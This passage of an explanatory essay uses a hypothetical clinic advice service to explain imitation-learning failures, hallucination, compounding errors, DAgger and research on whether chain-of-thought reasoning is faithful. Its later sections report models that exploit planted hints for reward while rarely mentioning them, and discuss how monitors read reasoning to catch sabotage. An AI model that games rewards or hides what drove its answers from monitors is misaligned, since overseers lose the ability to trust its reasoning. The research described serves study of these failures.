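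The service gets the lowest penalty by giving yes a probability of 0.8. If it draws its answers at that rate, it says yes to 80% of the patients with kidney disease, so 16% of all askers get a harmful yes. It also says no to 20% of the patients without kidney disease, who are another 16% of askers, so it is wrong 32% of the time. A service that always said yes would be wrong only 20% of the time, but all its errors would be harmful.

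However many example replies the engineers add, the average penalty cannot fall below 0.50 nats per question, whereas a service that could read the chart might bring it down to zero. The fault is also easy to miss, because if the engineers compare shares, as they planned to do for referrals, they will find 80% yes from both the nurses and the service. They will notice the problem only if they check each answer against the patient's chart, or if they send the same message several times and get different answers.

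The obvious fix is to give the service the chart. If that isn't possible, it should ask the patient about kidney problems. But the nurses never ask, because they can see the answer in the chart, so the records don't include this question, just as they don't include the offer of a nurse's call.

### Treating one's own answer as evidence

Hidden information causes further trouble once the conversation continues. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues explain this in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns that the expert opens each box half the time, and that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random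 and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the correct probability is still one half.

Let θ be the hidden fact and a the action. Someone who watches the expert should update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, under which P(θ|a) is proportional to P(a|θ) × P(θ). The factor P(a|θ) is included because the expert's choice depended on θ. The model's own choice did not depend on θ and carries no information about it, so the model should drop that factor and leave its beliefs unchanged: P(θ|do(a)) = P(θ). The notation do(a), from causal inference, marks the action as an *intervention*, meaning that something other than its usual causes produced it. You can learn about the weather by reading a barometer's needle, but not by pushing it with your finger. The model should still treat the result of its action as ordinary evidence, so if it opens a box and finds a frog, it should conclude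 that the prize was in the other box.

Suppose the clinic's nurses mistakenly say yes to 2% of the patients with kidney disease, and that swollen ankles are five times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The service has told a patient that she may take ibuprofen, and she writes back that her ankles are swollen. The service's own yes is not evidence about her kidneys, so the probability of kidney disease starts at 20% and the swelling raises it to 56%. If the service treats its yes as if a nurse had written it, the probability starts at 0.5% and rises to only 2.4%. The service will then probably go on advising her as if her kidneys were healthy.

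Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling task with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If an imitator treats its own pulls as the expert's, each pull multiplies the odds that the chosen lever is the best, relative to any other lever, by six. A loss divides those odds by only three, so the imitator becomes more confident in a lever even when it loses. Over twenty rounds, this imitator settled mostly on a wrong lever in two of three runs. An imitator that treated its pulls as interventions ended up mostly on the best lever in all three. Three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate.

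A language model is exposed to the same problem because it continues a text that contains both the user's words and its own. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the user's words reveal most of the hidden information, and large when they are ambiguous. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote questions that the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with false claims. When asked separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The wrong answer seems to have led the models to make claims they would otherwise have rejected, which is consistent with the effect Ortega and colleagues describe. However, people also tend to defend an answer once they have given it, and a model of human text might simply be copying that habit.

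Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called *counterfactual teaching*. During training, the imitator chooses its own action, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then shows what they would do next. At the clinic, the service would answer yes, and a nurse with the chart open would continue the conversation. She would retract that answer in one case in five, and the service would learn that the risk is still 20% after its own yes.

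Old records cannot replace the nurse. If the service says yes where the recorded nurse said no, the record doesn't show how the conversation would have continued. The engineers could switch to another record that starts with a yes, but it would come from a different patient, probably one with healthy kidneys. Ortega and colleagues note that this problem would remain even if the records contained every possible conversation. Learning to act correctly from records alone requires assumptions about what was hidden, and in 2021 they called this an open problem.

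### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Extra information can harm an imitator's performance, as missing information can. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A system that sees both the road and the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded driver's braking very well, but when the system is driving, the light comes on only after it brakes. With the dashboard covered, the same system has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and it drives well.

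The driver's previous action can mislead an imitator in the same way. Suppose a car records ten times a second whether the driver is braking, and in one hour the driver starts or stops braking twenty times. A policy that always repeats the previous action matches 99.94% of the 36,000 records. But if it starts with the brake released, it will never brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread among imitators that receive a history of observations.

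De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. One group of imitators saw the normal input, and the other also saw the previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. Both groups predicted the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly on records held back from training. When they had to act, the imitators with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, they scored lower even though their prediction error was also lower.

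Driving results that de Haan and colleagues took from earlier work show the same pattern without an artificial clue. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, an imitator that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that did not. But it drove worse on both measures, averaging 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and needing 2.9 interventions against 1.3. The collision counts varied a lot, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

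The clinic could easily make this mistake. If its software adds an "urgent" label when a nurse refers a patient, and the engineers leave the label in the exported messages, the service can learn to refer whenever it sees the label. It would then do well on old messages but miss emergencies in new ones, which have no label yet. Testing on held-out records cannot reveal the problem, because they contain the label too. The engineers have to test the service on messages as they arrive, or remove inputs one at a time and see whether it improves.

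De Haan and colleagues' remedy starts by training one network to act on any subset of its inputs. Each subset is a hypothesis about what the expert responds to. There are 2^n subsets of n inputs, or about a billion for 30 inputs, which is too many to test one by one, so the method estimates the value of each input separately. The evidence for these estimates comes either from asking the expert what to do in situations where the hypotheses disagree most, or from running the policies and comparing their total rewards.

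Letting the policies act brought the imitators close to normal performance on the two control tasks after tens of runs. Adversarial training needed about 1,500 runs on one of these tasks, a simulated hopping robot. Letting the policies act also helped in the Atari games, but asking the expert did not. The method needs inputs that separate the relevant quantities, such as the positions of the ball and the paddle, and performance dropped when the researchers mixed these quantities together. De Haan and colleagues tested their remedy only in simplified settings with an added clue.

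Later methods need less access to the expert. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the system's starting situation and use the results to hide misleading inputs. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the human demonstrator was looking to guide the imitator's attention, which restores some of the information that a list of actions leaves out. A clinic might do something similar by recording which parts of the chart a nurse opened before replying.

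### Teaching a model to state facts it lacks

In some replies the missing information is a fact. A nurse might write, "Your kidney test in March was normal," after checking the patient's chart. If the engineers train the service on this sentence without the chart, it cannot derive the test result. It can memorise the result for that patient, and it may also learn that a good reply mentions a reassuring test.

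Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether such examples make a model invent facts. They used Google's language model PaLM 2-S and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. Before fine-tuning, they collected 170 answers from the model to each question. If none was right, they labelled the fact unknown to the model. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

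The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. They did little harm while it had learned only a few, but its accuracy on other questions fell as training continued. When trained only on unknown facts, the model answered 37.5% of questions correctly if training stopped early, and 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. Its accuracy on facts it had reliably got right before fine-tuning dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to give answers that were not based on its stored knowledge.

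Either stopping training early or removing the unknown examples prevented most of the damage. A third option was to replace the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". With half of the training facts unknown, the model originally answered every test question and got 43.0% right. After the replacement, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers therefore fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. This is probably a good trade-off for a clinic, but it might not be for a quiz team.

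These figures come from one model and from answers a few words long, but other work supports the effect. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites an analysis in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions the way unfamiliar examples were answered in their training data, which would explain why teaching models to say "I don't know" works.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model will invent facts after pre-training even if every sentence it learned from was true. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned someone's birthday cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. But training rewards it for matching the distribution of human text, in which people state birthdays with confidence. The people who wrote those texts knew the dates, and the model copies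 the form of their statements without the knowledge.

The proof turns the language model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The model's error rate when generating text is then at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus some corrections. One of these corrections is small if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies, as pre-training tends to ensure. For arbitrary facts, the minimum error rate can be estimated from the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the data, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. A model can avoid such errors by always answering "I don't know", but then it no longer matches human text.

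Kalai and colleagues add that later training could remove many of these errors, but that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can only raise the score. They propose stating in each question how confident the model should be before answering, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so guessing would raise the expected score only if the model were more than 90% confident.

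The two explanations are compatible, but they cover different errors. Kalai and colleagues explain why a model invents facts even before fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues found that PaLM 2-S lost answers it had reliably given before, which the argument about rare facts does not explain. The clinic's engineers have reason to act on both explanations. They can delete test results from the training replies unless the service will see the chart, and they can stop penalizing "a nurse will call you today" for not matching the nurse's reply.

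### How small errors add up

A single wrong reply may be harmless but still lead the conversation somewhere the nurses never took it. Their records offer little guidance there, so the next reply is more likely to be wrong too. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting total error can grow with the square of the length of the task.

Suppose a task has T steps, and at each step the imitator departs from the demonstrator with probability ε, measured in situations that the demonstrator reached. The chance of at least one departure is at most εT. In the worst case, an imitator that departs once never recovers and loses one point for every step of the task, or T points, so the expected loss is at most εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this is 10 points out of a possible 100. Counting only the steps from the first departure onwards lowers the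 bound to about 5 points, but it still grows with T². Making the task ten times as long makes the bound a hundred times as high, although the actual loss can't exceed one point per step.

Now suppose the demonstrator corrects the imitator in situations that the imitator reaches, until the error rate there is also 0.001. If each mistake loses about one point before the imitator recovers, the expected loss is at most εT, or 0.1 points. But if one mistake can ruin the other 99 steps, as when a car drives off a bridge, the bound goes back to 10.

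*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain behavioural cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. The derivation above multiplies by T twice, once because every step is another chance to err and once because an error may spoil the whole task. Training with the logarithmic penalty can remove one of these factors. The penalty for a complete run is the sum of the penalties for its steps. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, a low average penalty for complete runs limits the chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run.

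They prove that after n recorded runs this chance is roughly ln|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies the imitator could have learned. The length of the run does not appear in the formula. If the imitator departs in 1% of runs, the expected loss of reward is at most 1 point for 100 steps and 10 points for 1,000, so this limit grows in proportion to the length of the run. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the imitator's length-adjusted loss of reward. In a simplified test with text, length made little difference, though the results were less clear.

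The proof assumes that the demonstrator's policy is among those the imitator can learn, and that the same policy applies at every step. If each step needs a separately learned rule, the quadratic growth returns. It can also return if the demonstrator acts partly at random. The ibuprofen service does not meet the first assumption, because no policy based only on the message can match a nurse who reads the chart.

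Robots pose another difficulty, because an imitator will practically never exactly reproduce a continuous quantity such as a steering angle. It can match a nurse's referral exactly, since that is one of a few options. Foster and colleagues' measure would count the steering imitator as departing from the demonstrator at every step, so the important question is whether small differences shrink or grow. If a deviation of 0.001 grows by 10% per step, it reaches almost 14 after 100 steps.

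Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially even in systems that look safe. In their examples, disturbances die out quickly both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. The imitator learns only from demonstrations and doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. The proof constructs two systems, each with its own expert, that can't be told apart from the demonstrations. An action rule that steadies one system destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. An imitator that follows the demonstrations closely therefore risks amplifying its own errors in one of the two systems.

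| Result | Main assumptions | How the cost can grow with length T |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Fixed error rate in the demonstrator's situations, no recovery from mistakes | T² |
| Correction in the imitator's own situations | Demonstrator available during training, mistakes cheap to recover from | T |
| Foster and colleagues | Logarithmic penalty, consistent demonstrator whose policy the imitator can learn, same policy at every step | T |
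| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, records only, smooth imitator without complex randomness | exponentially |

The exponential result applies to imitators whose actions vary smoothly with the situation and have either no randomness or the same amount in every situation. Simchowitz and colleagues found in simulation that two methods popular in robotics reduced the error. *Diffusion policies* generate an action by gradually refining random noise, which allows more complex randomness. *Action chunking* predicts several actions at once and carries them out before observing the situation again. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can also prevent the problem, even for plain behavioural cloning.

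Researchers often attribute the success of chunking to having fewer decisions at which errors can build up. With chunks of eight actions, 100 steps need only 13 decisions. But the robot also reacts later to surprises. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tests the usual explanation by reducing accumulated error another way, with human corrections.

### Correcting the imitator on its own runs

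The standard method for such corrections is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross and Bagnell developed with Geoffrey Gordon in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The imitator attempts the task, and the expert then gives the right action for each situation the imitator reached. The engineers add these examples to the earlier ones, retrain the imitator and repeat. The original tests included steering in a racing game, where the expert was a human, and Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program.

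Recent work suggests that corrections help robots learn considerably more than extra demonstrations do. *I3L* (2026) compares the two on eight tasks for robots that move around and handle objects. Adding 100 expert demonstrations raised the success rate by an average of 32.7 percentage points, while adding 100 runs with human corrections, collected over four rounds, raised it by 68.3. On four long tasks in the real world, corrections raised the success rate by an average of 81 points, 30 more than demonstrations did. Both methods used the same number of added runs, but they may not have required the same human effort, since someone has to watch the robot and step in to correct it.

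Corrections can also supply information missing from the original demonstrations. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), people demonstrated tasks while wearing sensors that recorded their positions and movements but not the commands a robot would need. These commands matter when the robot has to press against an object, because the same posture can go with very different forces. A policy trained on these records produced roughly the right motion. A person with virtual-reality controllers then corrected the robot as it worked, and after each round the researchers retrained the policy from scratch on the old and new data together. They found it easier to correct the policy than to control the robot for the entire task.

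Language agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, have the same problem. Developers often train a small model (the student) on the successful runs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student then makes mistakes that the teacher would not have made, and reaches situations that the training runs do not cover. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), a mixture of student and teacher produces each run, and the teacher supplies the right action for every situation in it. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) examines whether an agent makes better decisions if it also learns to explain its mistakes, since a corrected action alone does not include the reason for the correction.

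DAgger resembles counterfactual teaching because in both, an expert responds to what the imitator has just done. Ortega and colleagues note that the two differ in purpose. DAgger deals with unfamiliar situations, and its advantage shrinks as the imitator gets better at predicting the expert. But when the expert knows something the imitator cannot see, corrections remain necessary no matter how large the model is or how many records it has.

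The clinic's engineers should therefore consider what the nurse can see when she corrects the service. If she has the chart open, she takes back the yes whenever the patient has kidney disease. The service has only the message, so it learns to take back one yes in five at random. If she sees only the message, as with the extra replies in the clinic's specification, she will ask about kidney problems, and the service can learn to do the same.

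## Copying the reasoning as well as the result

A nurse who tells a patient with kidney disease not to take ibuprofen could also explain that it reduces blood flow to the kidneys. If the service copies only her advice, it learns a rule about one drug, but if it also copies her explanation, it may answer correctly about naproxen, a related painkiller that the examples never mention. The engineers could also read the service's explanations and notice when it gives a right answer for a bad reason.

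Process imitation has drawbacks, however. At one minute per reply, the nurses would need about 167 hours to explain all 10,000. Some of their reasoning will also be wrong. A nurse who thinks "she's only thirty, so it isn't her heart" will usually be right about chest pain, but a service that copies this reasoning will also apply it to the rare thirty-year-old who is having a heart attack. The service may also copy only the wording of the nurses' explanations, writing "because of your kidneys" when something else determined its answer.

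### Training on thoughts as well as actions

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, extended behavioural cloning to what demonstrators say while they work. They hope eventually to train on videos of people thinking aloud, such as players who narrate a video game. Their imitator has two parts. At each step, a thought generator reads the task, the observations and its own earlier thoughts, and writes a short sentence. An action generator reads the task, the observations and that sentence, and chooses an action. Training minimises the sum over all steps of

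−α log π(thought) − log π(action),

which is the penalty from behavioural cloning with a second term for the thoughts. Hu and Clune set α to 2, so an improbable thought costs twice as much as an equally improbable action.

The researchers tested the method in BabyAI, a simulated grid of nine rooms with locked doors and coloured objects. The imitator sees only the 7 × 7 squares in front of it and must follow written instructions, such as putting one object next to another. A hand-written solver, rather than people, produced the million demonstrations, and the researchers translated its internal states into "thoughts" like "open red door to explore". They added some random thoughts and actions to imitate the noise in real recordings.

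Thought Cloning learned much faster than behavioural cloning and ended with a higher success rate. It also beat a control network of almost the same design and size that wasn't trained on thoughts, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain. Its lead grew as the test tasks became longer and more complex than those in training. When the researchers replaced the imitator's thoughts with the solver's, it solved nearly every task. This shows that its actions depended on its thoughts, and that its main weakness was producing good ones.

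Hu and Clune read the imitator's thoughts as it worked and stopped it whenever it planned an action they had declared unsafe, such as touching anything red. This prevented almost all the forbidden actions without retraining. Reading the thoughts also helped them find a fault in an early version, which kept switching between wrong plans. It had trained only with the solver's correct thoughts and had never practised recovering from a wrong one, so they gradually replaced the solver's thoughts with the imitator's own during training.

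These results are about the best one could expect, because the solver's thoughts were its actual plans. People who think aloud skip steps and sometimes explain a choice after making it. Hu and Clune warn that their method could copy false but persuasive rationalisations. Their experiment shows that true reasons can help an imitator, but it didn't measure how often the reasons people give are true.

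### Marking the steps or only the answer

Developers who score a model's own attempts also have to choose whether to score the reasoning or the final answer. A pupil who works out 12 × 15 as 140 + 40 = 180 has made two mistakes that cancel out, since 10 × 15 is 150 and 2 × 15 is 30. Feedback on the final answer rewards this solution, while feedback on each step catches both mistakes.

In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using school-level word problems. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers with less labelling, but getting the steps right required feedback on the steps, or feedback from a model that had learned to imitate it. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that step-by-step feedback gave better results in mathematics. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) cites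 their work as a reason to ask whether each step is honest as well as correct.

The best-known reasoning models since then have mostly been trained by rewarding correct final answers. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, describe how the developers of DeepSeek's R1-Zero rewarded correct solutions and ignored the steps the model wrote before them. Wrong steps that led to the right answer received the same reward as correct ones. The clinic cannot simply adopt this approach, because no program can check whether a nurse's advice was right.

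Developers use imitation again when they train another model on the *reasoning traces* of such a system. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model writes before its answer. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a general language model on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. This raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, from 16.7% to 56.7%. The model clearly learned something from the traces, but the higher score alone does not show what it learned.

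### Training on altered reasoning

To find out, Li and colleagues took 4,618 correct traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in various ways and trained a separate copy of the student on each version. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that all end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
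| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| "Wait", "but" and similar sentences removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written solution | 49.5% |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5% |

Many false statements did the student little harm, but it did badly when the steps no longer followed from one another. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters much more than the content of individual steps. In the second-to-last row of the table, each written solution still explained the correct answer step by step, but training on these tidy explanations made the model worse. Li and colleagues think the model needs examples of reasoning that runs into errors and dead ends and recovers from them.

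The paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", nevertheless goes too far. When every digit in the training examples was random, the model failed almost completely, probably because it had learned to write random digits. Some of the smaller differences may also be noise, since AIME 2024 has 30 questions and a drop from 40.0% to 36.7% is a difference of one question.

In one version, where the researchers had deleted two thirds of the steps, the student copied the look of reasoning. It used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but its average score was 53.5%, about three points below the original's.

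Valmeekam and colleagues went further and gave the student reasoning about a different problem. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using reasoning traces from A*, a standard search algorithm. Each trace lists the squares A* examined and the estimated length of a route through each one. A program can check every line of such a trace, which is practically impossible for pages of English. In one version of the training data, the researchers paired each maze and its correct path with a trace from another maze.

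With no traces, the model solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same type. With correct traces it solved 79.9%, and with exchanged traces 83.3%. The difference was larger for models trained on cave-like mazes. On a type of cave they had not seen in training, the model with correct traces solved 62.1% and the model with exchanged traces solved 95.4%.

Reinforcement learning on final answers did not reliably improve the reasoning either. In one case, it raised the share of mazes solved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%, a decline that the success rate alone would not reveal.

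The two results are compatible, because an exchanged trace is still a complete search in the correct order, while Li and colleagues' shuffled traces were out of order. Valmeekam and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they exchanged only a few of the traces, and recovered as the share approached 100%. They suggest that consistency matters more than meaning.

It is less clear why an irrelevant trace helps at all. *State over Tokens* (2025) offers a partial explanation. A language model computes each token in a separate pass, and the tokens it has written carry the state of the computation from one pass to the next. They can do this even if the model doesn't use their English meaning, much as a knot in a handkerchief can remind someone of an appointment without describing it.

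Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that reasoning traces need not mean what they appear to mean, not that they never do. Most of their evidence comes from small models and a formal task, though they report similar results from fine-tuning a larger pre-trained model. In familiar mazes of the first type, 97.7% of the correct solutions also had a valid trace, so a model can learn to write sound reasoning. That share fell to between 52% and 62% on harder mazes, where the search took longer than any in training.

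Models can also copy reasoning from a worked example in the prompt. In a case from *From Harm to Help* (2025), the example split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each summed to about 18, to make two four-digit numbers as close as possible. The new problem was to find numbers with the same digits that are divisible by 22. The model wrote that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must both sum to 18. This is true if each digit appears once, because the digits total 36, the two sums must differ by a multiple of 11, and zero is the only possible difference. But the model had copied 18 from the example without deriving it, and a marker who checked only that line would have accepted it.

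### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers call a model's reasoning *faithful* if it accurately reports what led to the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a hint changed the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

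Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 reasoning models with public weights. One hint attributed a wrong answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and another to unauthorised access to the answer key. Models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. They acknowledged the answer-key hint 79.4% of the time but the earlier-conversation hint only 35.5% of the time. Model size explained very little of the variation.

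DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests the possible reasons are that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his definition of acknowledgement was broader. The scores also depend on the judge. The figures above come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which began with a search for telltale phrases, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, where a model can easily mention the professor and then present its conclusion as its own, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%.

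In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but it may also arise because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a patient who sees only the final answer would not learn what influenced it.

These rates may overstate dishonesty in some cases. A model that changes its answer for an unrelated reason will sometimes choose the suggested one by chance, and then it has no influence to report. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and warns that searching for mentions of the hint can mislead when a model repeats one that had no effect. Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them,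 though at a relatively low rate.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, offers a more fundamental reply. It treats the trace as a scratchpad that a model uses when a task is too complex to do in its head. If the hint gives the answer, the model doesn't need to write about it. METR therefore replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard problems that models could not solve or guess, and added clues of varying difficulty, some of which required several steps of calculation.

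When a model had to work through the clue in writing to use it, it nearly always showed the main steps or said it was using a clue. METR found three possible exceptions in 21,272 such runs. METR's standard for faithful reasoning here is looser than Anthropic's. If a clue says "7 + 8 * 2" and the model claims to have seen the multiplication in a dream, METR still counts the reasoning as faithful as long as the calculation is there.

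METR also had another model judge from the reasoning alone whether a clue had been used. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. This would be less useful if the behaviour were rare. If one response in a hundred used a clue, 10,000 responses would produce about 99 correct alarms and 376 false ones. METR had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and this might have made them mention the clues more often. However, attempts to make the models hide their reasoning did not change the main results much.

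Valmeekam and colleagues are unconvinced by this kind of monitoring and would prefer an independent check of the answers. The disagreement is partly about what to detect. A model that plans a long sabotage probably needs its scratchpad, which a monitor can read. But a model can give in to a patient who writes "my cousin is a doctor and says it's fine" without any calculation. Most of the clinic's risks are of this simpler kind, where the evidence for faithful reasoning is weakest.

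### Copying the way a person learns

Nurses also change how they reason. After seeing several patients return with the same side effect, a nurse may start asking about it. Her records would show how she worked before and after the change, but copying them would not be enough for the service to learn from experience as she does.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that an imitator cannot acquire this ability if its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed after training. He imagined a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error. An imitator watches it improve over a million rounds, and then engineers freeze the imitator's weights. Byrnes accepts that the imitator might play well, but he doubts that it would keep improving for the next ten million moves and discover strategies it had never seen, as the original program could.

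The original improves because each round changes its weights, and later changes build on earlier ones. The frozen imitator would have to reproduce that entire process in its *activations*, the temporary values it computes while reading. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a few such updates but not millions. An imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible algorithm and would eventually find the right one, but real models can learn only what fits into their architecture.

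Byrnes illustrates the problem with linear algebra. Suppose engineers remove all linear algebra from a language model's training data, then put several textbooks on the subject into the prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model could not solve difficult new problems or develop the field further. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrices and how to multiply them. A human student spends months learning this, and her brain changes as she learns, so she can understand a sentence in week ten that made no sense to her in week one. The model processes that sentence with the same weights every time, and has only a fixed number of layers to do it in.

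Critics answered that the model can take notes. Once it has worked out what a matrix is, it can write down an explanation in terms it already understands, and later passes can start from there. Writing a token also feeds the result of the last layer back into the first, so the total number of steps is no longer limited by the number of layers. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write notes that suit it especially well. Byrnes replied that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that notes are just more text for a model that lacks the concepts. The critic who pressed this point agreed that current models are bad at such learning but thought further scaling might change that.

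Another suggestion was to train the model on its own notes, or to have a second network turn a new document directly into changes to the weights. Byrnes does not consider this a counterexample, because if it worked, the learning would come from an algorithm that updates the weights and not from an ability the model had acquired by imitation. He also doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful new concepts this way, but treats that as a separate question.

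Others proposed an imitator that already contains a mechanism for learning, such as a large internal memory that it keeps updating. Some researchers have trained models on the learning histories of other programs and reported that the models then learned new tasks without changing their weights. Byrnes objects that these experiments do not separate learning a skill from learning how to learn. He suggests a test in which the recorded history ends before the original program has finished improving. An imitator that had copied the way of learning should improve beyond the best performance in the record. One critic reported a small success of this kind. A network with a memory imitated a simple learning rule for choosing between slot machines. The network trained on runs of 50 steps and was still learning at step 100. This task is far simpler than developing a new field of mathematics, but the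 result suggests that an imitator can copy some simple ways of learning.

Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so both sides are still making predictions. The clinic doesn't depend on the outcome. A new guideline on painkillers uses concepts the model already has, so the engineers can put it in the prompt. They can also retrain the service every few months on recent replies. But they should not expect a service trained on ten years of a nurse's records to improve over the next ten years as she would.

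### Whether the clinic should record reasons

The clinic should train the service mainly on replies and record reasons only where they add something. A reason for "rest and drink plenty" adds little. For a referral, a dose or a refusal, the nurse could note the deciding fact and what would have changed her answer, for example "kidney disease; would say yes without it". Notes for 500 replies, at a minute each, would take a little over eight hours. She should write each note before the reply, since afterwards she may only justify what she has already said. A doctor should review the notes for errors. The service also needs access to the facts the notes mention, or it will learn to invent them.

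To find out whether the reasons help, the engineers can train three versions of the service. One learns from replies alone, one from replies with their reasons, and one from replies with reasons written for other patients, as in the maze experiment. The engineers should then test all three on questions the records do not cover, such as the one about naproxen. If the second version does no better than the first, the nurses can stop writing notes. If the third does as well as the second, the benefit does not come from the content of the reasons.

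The engineers should be more cautious about using the service's reasons to explain its replies. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers treated a model's chain of thought as a way to interpret its decisions. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* (2025) notes that some production models show only a summary of their reasoning, so if the clinic uses a commercial model, the text on the screen may not be the original reasoning.

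Changing the inputs is a better test. The engineers can edit "kidney disease" out of a generated reason and see whether the reply changes from no to yes. If the reply stays the same, it did not depend on that part of the reason. They can also send the same question with and without the sentence about the cousin who is a doctor. If the answer changes, that sentence influenced it, whatever reason the service gives.

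## Human traits that arrive with human text

The clinic's engineers can delete the nurses' personal remarks, correct the doses and have a doctor review the reasons. But they are fine-tuning a pre-trained model, which has already learned to predict the writing of millions of people the clinic didn't choose. Some of what it learned will show up in its replies as *unplanned traits*, which are properties of the imitator that nobody chose to copy but that came with what was copied. Common ones are popular misconceptions, errors of judgement, talk of having a body, expressions of panic, and ideas from fiction about how an AI behaves.

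### Repeating what people get wrong

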